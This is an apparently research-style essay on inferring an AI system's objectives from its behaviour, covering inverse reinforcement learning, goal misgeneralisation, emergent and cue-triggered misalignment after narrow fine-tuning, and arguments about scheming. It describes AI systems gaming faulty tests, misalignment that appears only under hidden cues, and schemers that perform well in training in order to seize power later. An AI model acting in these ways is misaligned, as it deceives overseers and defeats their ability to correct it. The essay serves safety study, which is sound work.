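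The average reward is a sensible choice for someone who wants to act well on the agent's behalf, because the behaviour that does best on average over all the reward functions is also the best behaviour for their average. It is less suitable for predicting what the agent will do. In the two rooms, the limits must allow v to range from about −27 to 27 to guarantee that they include every reward function with values between −1 and 1. Of the reward functions within those limits that fit the behaviour, more than nine in ten predict that the agent will spend over 95 per cent of its time in one room after the rewiring, some in A and others in B. The average of their predictions is 49 per cent in A, whereas the average reward predicts 20 per cent.

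*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* proposes choosing the smallest reward function that fits. It minimises

Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)²,

where ρ(s, a) is the share of the time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. In an image, the corresponding choice is the normal flow. There is always exactly one solution, which the paper calls a "canonical representative" of the reward functions that fit. It doesn't claim that this is the agent's true reward function.

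In the two rooms, where the bonus for being in A is d = v(A) − v(B) and the bonus for the acts is b = 1.386 − 0.9d, applying the rule means minimising d² + b². The solution is d = 0.689 and b = 0.766, so in this solution the agent likes both being in A and the acts themselves. It is predicted to spend 46 per cent of its time in A after the rewiring. Because one large bonus adds more to the sum of squares than two moderate ones, the rule splits the reward between being in A and the acts, even if the agent likes only one of them.

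### Similar features, similar rewards

The closest counterpart to Horn and Schunck's method is Gaussian-process IRL, which Levine, Popovic and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, introduced to handle rewards that are not a weighted sum of features. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Here the inputs are the features of a situation and the output is its reward. A common formula for the correlation between the rewards of two situations with features x and x′ is

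k(x, x′) = exp(−½ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²),

where the weight wᵢ determines how much feature i matters. Situations with identical features have a correlation of 1, and the correlation falls towards 0 as the features become more different.

For example, suppose two rewards each have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The prior's penalty is its negative logarithm without the constant part. This penalty is 0.53 if both rewards are 1, but 10 if one is 1 and the other is −1. The prior is literally a smoothness prior, because it penalises differences between correlated rewards.

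The method estimates the rewards u at a selection of feature values, often those of the states that the agent visited. It chooses u and the weights w to maximise

log P(data | r) + log P(u, w).

The first part measures how well the rewards explain the behaviour, and the second measures how plausible they are under the prior. Levine and colleagues then estimate the rewards of all other states from those in u, giving more weight to states with similar features. If the only known reward is 1, a state whose reward has a correlation of 0.9 with it gets 0.9, and one with a correlation of 0.1 gets 0.1. Horn and Schunck's method also fills gaps from their surroundings, but it carries a velocity across a blank region of any size, whereas under this prior the estimated reward returns to the mean of zero when no similar state's reward is known.

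The positions of pixels in an image determine which are neighbours, but for rewards, what counts as a neighbour depends on the features the observer has chosen to describe. Levine and colleagues reduce this problem by estimating each feature's relevance from the behaviour, but their method can only consider features the observer has listed.

### Three meanings of "smooth"

To apply a smoothness prior to the two rooms, the observer has to decide which of the agent's four possible acts are neighbours. The observer can pair acts that involve the same button, take place in the same room, or lead to the same room in the original wiring. These are the only three ways to divide the acts into two pairs, and each reflects a reasonable idea of similarity.

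If the observer penalises the squared difference in reward within each pair, the three choices give these results:

| Acts treated as neighbours | Penalty | v(A) − v(B) | Smallest penalty | Predicted time in A after the rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button, different rooms | 2(d² + b²) | 0.689 | 2.12 | 46% |
| Same room, different buttons | 2b² | 1.540 | 0 | 80% |
| Same destination | 2d² | 0 | 0 | 20% |

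Penalising differences between rooms for the same button is the most direct equivalent of Horn and Schunck's penalty, because it compares neighbouring states. In this example, it chooses the same reward function as the least-squares rule. If we instead penalise differences between buttons in the same room, we conclude that the agent likes being in A, as we did with the restriction to states. Penalising differences between acts with the same destination gives v = 0, as maximum entropy and the average over the feasible set did.

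Under this last penalty, we would predict that the agent will mostly be in B after the wires change, because each press keeps its reward. If the same numbers were rewards for arriving in a room, the agent would still head for A 80 per cent of the time. The agent's behaviour in the original rooms also can't show whether the rewards are for presses or for arriving in a room.

An observer cannot single out one of these penalties by asking which explains the behaviour most simply. That test counts against comparing acts with the same button, because the smallest penalty is then 2.12, but the other two penalties both reach zero and make opposite predictions.

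Estimating which features are relevant doesn't resolve the tie. If the observer describes each act by its room and its button, a Gaussian process can fit the behaviour perfectly without using the button, and it predicts 80 per cent. If the observer records the destination instead of the room, the method can still fit perfectly without using the button, but it predicts 20 per cent.

### Keeping every reward function that fits

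Another option is not to choose a reward function at all. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods take an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and treat it as the true one, without estimating how costly a mistake would be. They propose using the whole set and choosing the answer x that achieves

min over x of max over r in F of L(r, x).

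F is the feasible set, and L(r, x) is the loss from giving answer x when the true reward function is r. The observer finds the largest loss that each answer could give for any reward function in F, and picks the answer for which this loss is smallest.

Suppose the observer has to predict what share of its time the agent will spend in A after the rewiring, and the loss is the size of the error. If all four rewards lie between −1 and 1, the reward functions that fit the behaviour imply shares from 12 to 86 per cent. The safest prediction is the midpoint, 49 per cent, which can be wrong by at most 37 percentage points. Without a limit on the rewards, the safest prediction is 50 per cent, which can be wrong by almost 50 points.

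Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for a given question. This loss depends on the question as well as the data, and is zero, for example, if the question is which policy is best in the original rooms. When the loss is too large, they recommend collecting more feedback or, if none is available, accepting a weaker guarantee.

In their paper on average rewards, Lazzati and Metelli note that preparing for the worst case can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. It still requires an assumption about how large the rewards can be, and they say it isn't clear what bias a particular limit introduces. The observer in the two rooms can guarantee an error of at most 37 points only by assuming that the rewards lie between −1 and 1.

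In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) also start from the feasible set, but they shrink it before choosing one reward function. They combine records from several imperfect demonstrators and assume the observer knows an upper limit on how far each one falls short of the best possible behaviour. These limits rule out any reward function under which a demonstrator would fall further short than their limit allows. Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining set can identify the best behaviour even if no demonstrator comes close to it, as long as the demonstrators cover enough different situations between them.

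Many reward functions can remain, including a constant one. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward function that gives the demonstrators the largest average advantage over a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse. This uses Ng and Russell's idea of a margin, but measures it against a specific baseline instead of the best alternative.

They tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that moved the agent from one square to another. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured the error as how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under the inferred reward function. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum entropy IRL it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method rewards whatever the demonstrators do often, including their mistakes.

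They also trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five tools, using demonstrators who each knew one tool. With all five demonstrators, the model scored the best answer above a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

These results show that adding data from demonstrators with different abilities can narrow the choice considerably. But even if every remaining reward function makes the best behaviour optimal, those functions may still make different behaviour optimal in a new environment.

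### Why a longer record of the same behaviour doesn't help

More data usually makes a prior matter less, but in the two rooms each press is equally likely under every reward function that fits the policy. An observer who starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the agent likes being in A rather than the acts will therefore have the same odds after a million presses.

A method that reports a single reward function can hide this problem. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* proves that its estimate gets closer to the least-squares reward as the record grows. Suppose the agent's only preference is for being in A. A longer record makes the observer more certain of a reward function that predicts the agent will spend 46 per cent of its time in A after the rewiring, when the true figure is 80 per cent. The statistical error shrinks towards zero, but it measures the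 estimate's distance from the reward function the rule would choose with unlimited data, not from the agent's own.

Applying the same rule in both environments can reveal the mistake. For the agent that likes only being in A, the least-squares rule gives a bonus of 0.766 for pressing "stay" in A and "switch" in B before the rewiring, and the same bonus for the opposite buttons afterwards. Whatever combination of being in A and the original acts the agent likes, this rule gives different reward functions in the two environments, unless the agent has no preferences.

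The rule that compares buttons in the same room gives a consistent answer for an agent that likes being in A. For an agent that likes the acts, its answer changes from liking A before the rewiring to liking B afterwards. Setting v = 0 gives a consistent answer for an agent that likes the acts, but not for one that likes being in A.

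## Why objectives need not vary smoothly

The three smoothness penalties gave different results for the two rooms because each defined neighbouring acts differently. Horn and Schunck didn't have to choose a definition because pixels lie on a grid, but the situations an AI system meets have no such grid.

### Situations come without distances

One could measure the distance between two states by the number of actions needed to get from one to the other. For a coding agent, the state just before it deletes a user's files would then be close to the state just after, although few objectives would assign the two equal value. Two almost identical tasks for different users would be infinitely far apart, because no sequence of actions leads from one to the other.

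The alternative, as in Gaussian-process IRL, is to treat situations with similar features as neighbours. The result then depends on which features the observer picks and on their units. Suppose an observer describes the coding agent's finished work by two features: u is 1 if the program does what the user wants and 0 if it doesn't, and p is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The reward is a·u + b·p. As long as the tests are sound, a working program scores 1 on both features and a broken one scores 0 on both, so the observer can infer only the sum of a and b from the agent's behaviour. If that sum is 1, the equation a + b = 1 is a constraint line, like the one for a pixel. Once a test is faulty, the agent has to choose between a program that does what the user wants, which is worth a, and one that passes, which is worth b.

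Small values of a and b mean that the reward changes little as the features change, so a² + b² is a natural smoothness penalty. It is smallest when both are 0.5, which predicts that the agent has no preference about which program it hands in. But suppose the observer records the test results as 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1. The information is the same, but a weight of 0.1 on the test score now has the same effect as a weight of 1 did before. Minimising the penalty then gives a reward of 0.01 for a program that does what the user wants and 0.99 for one that passes the faulty test. Both solutions fit the agent's record exactly, so the record can't show which scale is right.

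The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that this difficulty affects any inference from past cases to new ones. He used the word "grue" for things that are either green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but they imply different colours for an emerald first examined after that date.

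Goodman argued that the date in grue's definition does not make the property artificial, because whether a definition needs a date depends on the vocabulary we start from. Let "bleen" be the reverse of grue, so that it covers blue things examined before the date and green things not examined before then. Someone who grew up with the words grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise", and would see green as the property that changes.

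The coding agent's two possible goals are related in the same way, and neither is artificial. An agent that wants the tests to pass does what the user wants when the tests are sound and something else when they are faulty, so its objective changes at the fault if we describe it in terms of the user's wishes. An agent that wants to do what the user wants makes sound tests pass and leaves faulty ones failing, so its objective changes at the fault if we describe it in terms of the tests.

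Goodman's solution was to prefer words, such as "green", that people have often used in predictions. This is reasonable for emeralds, but it relies on how humans have used language, and a neural network may not treat the same features as basic.

### Objectives that change at a condition

An objective can change at a particular date, like grue. An agent might do what its users want until a certain day, or for every customer but one, or only when the sum of money involved is below some limit. It still has a single reward function as long as the state includes the date, the customer and the sum, so the theorems about which reward functions fit its behaviour still hold, but the reward function isn't smooth.

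A sudden change in behaviour doesn't always mean a sudden change in the objective. Suppose an agent's reward for reporting a fault is the number of people affected minus 10.5, and its reward for staying silent is 0. If it always chooses the action with the higher reward, it stays silent when a fault affects 10 people and reports one that affects 11, even though the reward for reporting rises by the same amount with each additional person. An observer looking for sudden changes in the objective has to consider how strongly the agent prefers one action to the other, as well as which action it takes.

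If the observer has data from both sides of a border, a smoothness prior blends the two objectives, as Horn and Schunck's method blends the speeds of the wall and the van. If all the data come from one side, the prior extends the familiar objective past the border, and it can do so with great confidence. Suppose an agent's reward for following instructions is 1 until day 150 and −1 from then on. An observer who knows its value on day 100 wants to predict it for day 200. In a Gaussian process with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, let the correlation between days that are t days apart be

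exp(−½(t/1000)²).

The estimate for day 200 is then 0.995, with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the true value is 20 standard deviations away. If the observer assumes a time scale of 100 days instead of 1000, the estimate is a much more cautious 0.61, with a standard deviation of 0.80. But the reward never changes up to day 100, so daily observations over that period would favour 1000 days. A method that estimates the time scale from those observations would therefore become more confident in the wrong estimate for day 200.

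Borders are less of a problem in vision than in inferring objectives, because the camera usually records both sides. Horn and Schunck mention that sudden changes in optical flow can help divide an image into separate objects. Errors at outlines also affect only a small share of the image, whereas if an objective changes on some date, predictions can be wrong for every situation after that date.

### What training might tell an observer

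A smoothness prior for motion is based on how solid bodies move. For AI systems, the most plausible basis for a similar prior is the way training shapes them. Many different networks would do equally well on the same training tasks, and training's tendency to produce some of them rather than others is called its inductive bias. If that bias favoured objectives that stay the same across some recognisable range of situations, an observer could base a prior on it.

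Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this bias in small networks that learned to play video games. In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still avoid obstacles, but it was pursuing something other than the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

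The success rate alone can hide this. In a repetition of the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin 59.13 per cent of the time, while a program that only moved right and jumped at random got it 55.50 per cent. The trained agent ran past coins and then jumped up and down at the far end.

Langosco and colleagues point out that training here faces much the same ambiguity as inverse reinforcement learning. As long as the coin is always at the end, pursuing the coin and going right earn the same reward, so more levels of this kind don't distinguish the two objectives. But placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level also collected them everywhere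 else. In both cases, the agent generalised an objective from a few situations to many new ones.

Other games gave less encouraging results. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The rewards did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the way it learned. An observer who had assumed that objects of the same shape are neighbours would have predicted the wrong choice.

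One experiment also casts doubt on whether there is always a single objective to infer. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated the value of each state. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far. Yet the value estimates were highest just before the wall. The same training had led the first component to favour going right and the second to favour being at the wall.

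### How far narrow training spreads

Language models have provided stronger evidence that training on one kind of task can change behaviour on many others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to answer programming requests with insecure code. The trained models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

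Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite a finding by Soligo, Turner and colleagues that models learn general misalignment much more easily than misalignment in one area only. Zhang and colleagues then looked for a way of training that would keep misalignment from spreading to other areas. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using many schedules for how much each training step changes the model. They searched for pairs of runs in which the one that had learned the advice better also gave better answers on other subjects. In tests with at least 200 questions, the largest such difference was about 4 points out of 100. In general, the better a run had learned the risky advice, the worse its other answers were.

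These results fit a prior under which objectives stay the same across subjects, but the experiments measure what models write in reply to questions, and a general tendency to give bad answers isn't necessarily an objective. The misalignment also spreads unevenly. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question. They also found that training on even the most popular answers from a chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, although training on the least popular answers caused more. Further training may therefore cause part of the effect by eroding the good behaviour that earlier training had produced.

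How much misalignment researchers find also depends on how they measure it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that rates shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the reason for the spread remains contested. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed at first to erase the misalignment almost at once, largely because the training answers differed in length. After correcting for length, the researchers could again make the models misaligned and realign them repeatedly.

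### Borders at small cues

Researchers disagree about whether mixing harmless examples into the training data stops misalignment from spreading. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) traces much of the disagreement to the length of the test prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless examples can leave the misalignment in place but make it appear only under certain conditions.

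In one experiment, they trained the language model GPT-4o on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the others were normal. None of the model's answers were misaligned when they asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3 per cent were when they asked how to make one in the maritime industry. The rate was also zero when the prompt mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent when it mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

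In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. But with a standing instruction to write its answers as a piece of Python text, the rate on the same questions was 25.0 per cent, and it was still 22.3 per cent when only a fifth of the examples were insecure code.

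The bad behaviour therefore spread from recipes to business advice, but only when the question had to do with the sea. Most people would say that a question about making money is more like the same question with "in the maritime industry" added than like a fish recipe, so predicting from that idea of similarity would have given the wrong answer here.

The cues can also be hard to guess. To keep a model from learning a bad behaviour as a general habit, Dubiński and colleagues added to its training examples a statement that presented the behaviour as acceptable. The habit disappeared from the usual tests, but statements of a similar form brought it back, including some with the opposite meaning.

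Clean data can even cause a model to learn such a condition. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), working mainly with small language models, found cases where training examples linked to an unwanted trait had little effect on their own. When the researchers added clean examples of the same kind that lacked some incidental cue, the model learned to show the trait when the cue was present and to behave normally otherwise.

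Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression that has the same form as the one for the coding agent's two features. Let a be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task and b the part it attributes to the cue. If task and cue always occur together, the data fix only a + b = 1, and the regulariser determines the split. It favours the task, because the task is a much larger feature than the cue and needs only a small weight, just as the test score did when the observer recorded it as 0 or 10. A trait that the model attributes to the task hardly shows in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, which adds the equation a = 0. The two lines cross at a = 0 and b = 1, so the model attributes the whole trait to the cue. Clarke and colleagues call this a simplified hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why enough of the original examples sometimes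 had the effect without any clean ones.

The experiments suggest that behaviour learned in training spreads across many situations but can stop at a contrast in the training data. A model trained only on insecure code became misaligned on many subjects, while one that also saw ordinary conversations was misaligned mostly on prompts that resembled code. This supports a prior that objectives are piecewise constant, with borders where the training data differ. But the researchers put these contrasts into the data deliberately, so the results don't show how often borders form without such a contrast.

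### Counting the objectives that fit

Some researchers have tried to derive a prior over objectives by counting them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of such an argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

The best-known case concerns scheming, where an AI system performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A schemer's behaviour may change completely once it has a real chance of success, which is an extreme example of a condition that observers haven't yet seen. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out the argument using a system rewarded for collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, the system has to want gold coins, something that closely matches them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything, such as to maximise the number of paperclips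 or staples over all time, because doing well in training would help it gain the power to pursue that goal. Good performance in training is therefore compatible with many more scheming goals than other goals.

Taken literally, this argument assigns the same probability to every goal that fits, and Carlsmith doubts that this is justified. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat at a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Training may likewise select for one kind of model over another. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, 100 training steps that each halved the possibilities would cancel the advantage, and large training runs have far more steps. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version of the argument, in which many different goals lead to scheming, so scheming deserves to be taken seriously unless there is a good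 reason to rule it out. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model of somewhat more than human ability that understands its situation and has gone through standard training on long, realistic tasks.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks can't learn anything general. It describes a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible pairs. Almost all the functions that give the right answers for those 992 pairs give wrong answers for most others, yet the network learned to add pairs it had never seen. Belrose and Pope attribute the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to outcomes we have no reason to distinguish. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For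 example, we can give any event a probability of 50 per cent by saying that it will either happen or not.

Replies posted below Belrose and Pope's essay defend counting parameter settings instead of functions. Many more settings of a network's parameters produce simple functions than complicated ones, so this way of counting predicts that networks will generalise. One defender of the essay answers that this argument relies on simplicity, not on the number of goals. The same person cites CoinRun, where countless strange rules would have fitted the few levels with a moved coin, but the agent learned to look for coins. Another reply objects that the CoinRun agent was far too simple to scheme. If a system can plan around its training, it will give the right answers whatever its goals are, so its good performance doesn't narrow down what they are.

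Belrose and Pope also argue that scheming is unlikely because neural networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could succeed. This is close to a smoothness prior, and it contributes to their estimate that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. But GPT-4o's misalignment rate rose from under 0.4 per cent to over 20 per cent when only the required format changed. A bias towards gradual change therefore does not prevent sharp borders when the training data contain a contrast, though it might still make them rare when the data contain none.

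Belrose and Pope also doubt that a system has a goal beyond its patterns of behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots, since in the frog's surroundings these are nearly always the same. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact about this, and that training only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet. But whatever we call the frog's goal, there is a fact about what it does when it sees a black dot that isn't a fly. Belrose and Pope themselves say it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

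### What a better prior would need

One possible fix is to cap the penalty for change, as is done to let motion change sharply at an object's outline. But if there are data on only one side, a sharp change adds to the penalty without improving the fit, so the best solution never has one beyond the data.

An observer who wants to allow for unseen borders therefore has to assume how common they are. Suppose there are 100 untested conditions, such as particular dates, users and formats, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of changing the objective. The chance that at least one changes it is then 63 per cent. If the chance for each is 0.01 per cent, the chance that at least one changes it is 1 per cent. The agent's past behaviour fits both assumptions equally well.

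The training data are a better guide, because the borders in these experiments followed contrasts in the data. A developer could search the data for incidental features that accompany only some kinds of examples, then test the model with and without each feature. Checking examples one at a time would not be enough, since Clarke and colleagues found that examples with little effect alone could have a strong effect when combined with others.

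Another repair would be to define neighbouring situations by how the model represents them. A neural network turns each prompt into long lists of numbers called activations, and an observer could treat prompts with similar activations as neighbours. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this. They could predict between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in answer quality across prompts after the narrow training from the activations those prompts produced before it.

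They also found that the more a test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, the more similarly training tended to change both. Overlap at the end of the prompt explained 84 per cent of the variation in similarity halfway through the network, but only 26 per cent at the last layer. Overlap averaged over the whole prompt explained 25 per cent halfway through. The observer still has to choose which activations to compare, and that choice needs testing on models whose borders are already known.

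Activations from before the narrow training also can't show where the border is by themselves. If one copy of a model learns from poisonous fish recipes and another from poisonous desserts, both start with the same distances between prompts but may end up with borders in different places. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that if the original model alone determined the outcome, training it on different subjects would lead to nearly the same scores on every question, which it didn't. Activations from after the training might reveal the border, but the observer can compare them only for prompts that someone has thought to try.

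## When the link from objective to behaviour is unknown or shifts under observation

The brightness equation depends on an assumption about how a moving surface changes an image, and this assumption can fail without any sign in the data. Horn and Schunck give the example of a ball of a single colour, shaded on one side, that turns on the spot. The brightness of each part of the image depends on which way the surface faces there, so the shading stays put while the surface moves, and the optical flow is zero everywhere. Optical flow can also appear when the surface is still, as when a film plays on a screen. A highlight on a shiny object moves with the reflection of the lamp, not with the surface.

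An observer could not detect the mistake from the images of the ball. Et is zero at every pixel, so a velocity of zero satisfies every brightness equation exactly. The brightness gradient also points in different directions at different places on the ball, so the constraint lines cross as they do at a corner, and zero is the only solution. The smoothness prior does not cause this mistake, and a sharper camera would not correct it. Horn and Schunck avoided it in their experiments by painting a pattern on their simulated sphere and lighting the sphere evenly from all directions.

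When an observer infers an objective, the corresponding assumption concerns the planner, the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, including any errors or biases. The formulas for the feasible set apply when the observer knows the planner, such as a perfect optimiser or a noisy agent with a given λ. Suppose a coding agent keeps submitting programs that pass a faulty test. The cause could be its reward function, if its objective is to make the tests pass, or its planner, if its objective is to do what the user wants but it is bad at noticing faults. An observer who assumes that the agent notices every fault will attribute the behaviour to the reward function in both cases.

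### Any objective fits, given the right planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer if both the agent's planner and its reward function are unknown. They assume the observer already knows the environment and the agent's complete policy, so watching the agent for longer would add no information. They describe the agent as a pair (p, R), where the planner p turns the reward function R into a policy p(R). The pair is compatible with the agent's behaviour if p(R) is the observed policy.

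Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, and the more troubling part of the paper is how simple some of the compatible pairs are. Suppose the agent in the two rooms never makes a mistake, and always presses "stay" in A and "switch" in B. Here are five pairs that fit, with the room each one predicts the agent will end up in after someone crosses the wires:

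| Planner | Reward function | Room after the rewiring |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the buttons that bring the most reward in the long run | 1 for being in A, 0 for being in B | A |
| Presses "stay" in A and "switch" in B, whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | B |
| Presses the button with the highest immediate reward | 1 for "stay" in A and "switch" in B, 0 for other presses | B |
| Presses the button with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for "stay" in A and "switch" in B, 0 for other presses | B |
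| Chooses the buttons that bring the least reward in the long run | −1 for being in A, 0 for being in B | A |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three pairs in the middle degenerate. If the agent still heads for A after the rewiring, the degenerate pairs no longer fit its behaviour, but the observer can make them fit by adding the new button presses to the planner's habits or to the list of rewarded acts. Observing the agent in more environments cannot rule out every change of this kind.

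The last pair agrees with the top one in every environment, so it needs no repair. An agent that wants to avoid A but chooses as badly as possible behaves the same as one that wants A and chooses well. In general, if (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative.

The same problem arises with the noisy agent. Its policy satisfies λ log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s), which still holds for the same π if λ, r and V are all multiplied by the same number. Multiplying by 2 only changes the units, but multiplying by −1 reverses the agent's preferences. The formula for the feasible set avoids this by taking λ to be positive, which assumes that the agent takes better actions more often.

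The reversed pair makes all the same predictions, so it is harmless to someone who only wants to predict the agent. It matters to someone who wants to help the agent get what it wants, which was Armstrong and Mindermann's concern because the agent they had in mind was a human. They cite a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues showing that, whatever policy a helper follows, there is a reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could cause.

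The difference between an AI system's planner and its reward matters when the planner improves. Suppose a developer makes the coding agent better at noticing faults. An agent that handed in faulty programs because it missed the faults will now report them, but one whose objective was to get the tests to pass may get better at making them pass.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle the matter

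The reversed pair seems absurd, and one might try to exclude both it and the degenerate pairs by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. Under the corresponding prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability.

Their argument that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest has two steps. First, a few more lines of code turn any compatible pair into the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. Second, a few more lines turn the policy into each degenerate pair, for example by declaring the policy to be a habit and setting all rewards to zero. Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes 10,000 bits and each step adds at most 100. The policy then takes at most 10,100 bits, and each degenerate pair takes at most 10,200.

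Even if a habit covers thousands of environments, its shortest description might be "press whichever button an agent that wanted A would press". That description contains the whole sensible explanation and adds that the agent wants nothing. The reversed pair is also nearly as short as the sensible one, because it adds only two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that, for people, the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong this bias is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals change their minds about what is rational. A particular explanation therefore contains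 information that isn't in the behaviour.

The paper presents this last claim as a conjecture. In comments published in NeurIPS's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), a referee of an earlier draft objected that it was a strong assumption without enough support, but the authors' reply persuaded the referee. The conjecture may not hold for every AI system. If a chess program consists of a search procedure and a formula for scoring positions, that pair may be about as short as any description of its play. Even then, a program that searches for the worst move according to the negated formula is only slightly longer.

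Simplicity also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs a very long program. Their argument would fail in that language, so they restrict it to languages in which the basic steps, such as reversing a sign, are short. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Goodman's puzzle about "grue" raises the same difficulty. An observer would already need to know the right answer to choose a language that favours it.

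Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate pairs among the simplest. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function doesn't exclude a reward of zero. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three degenerate pairs, but probably still allows mixtures that explain behaviour as habit in some situations and greed in others.

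### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about likely rewards or planners that don't come from observing behaviour. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions. For example, if a world chess champion makes a weak move against a computer with $700,000 at stake, we assume it was a mistake, but the same move against a young daughter who is learning the game may have been deliberate.

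Language models may be able to supply these assumptions, because they have learned from a huge number of descriptions of what people want and do. Given a short description, even GPT-3, a model from 2020, could tell the champion's two games apart. In practice, this lets an observer work around the theorem in many everyday human cases, although the model's words still have to refer to the right things in the world. It is less clear how much this helps when the agent is an AI system, because the model's assumptions come mostly from descriptions of people, and an AI system may make different kinds of mistakes.

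Another reply is that the theorem applies only to inference from behaviour, and observers usually know more than that. Humans evolved by natural selection, so it is hard to believe that they want to starve but keep eating by mistake. This is useful evidence, but it relies on already having some idea of what evolved creatures tend to want.

The developer of an AI system knows the training signal. Suppose training rewarded the agent for reaching A. Because training responds to what an agent does, an agent that tried to avoid A but always reached it would have received the same reward as one that wanted to reach A. The training signal therefore makes the second explanation more likely only if training produces planners that pursue their objectives more readily than planners that act against them. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how networks learn and needs separate evidence.

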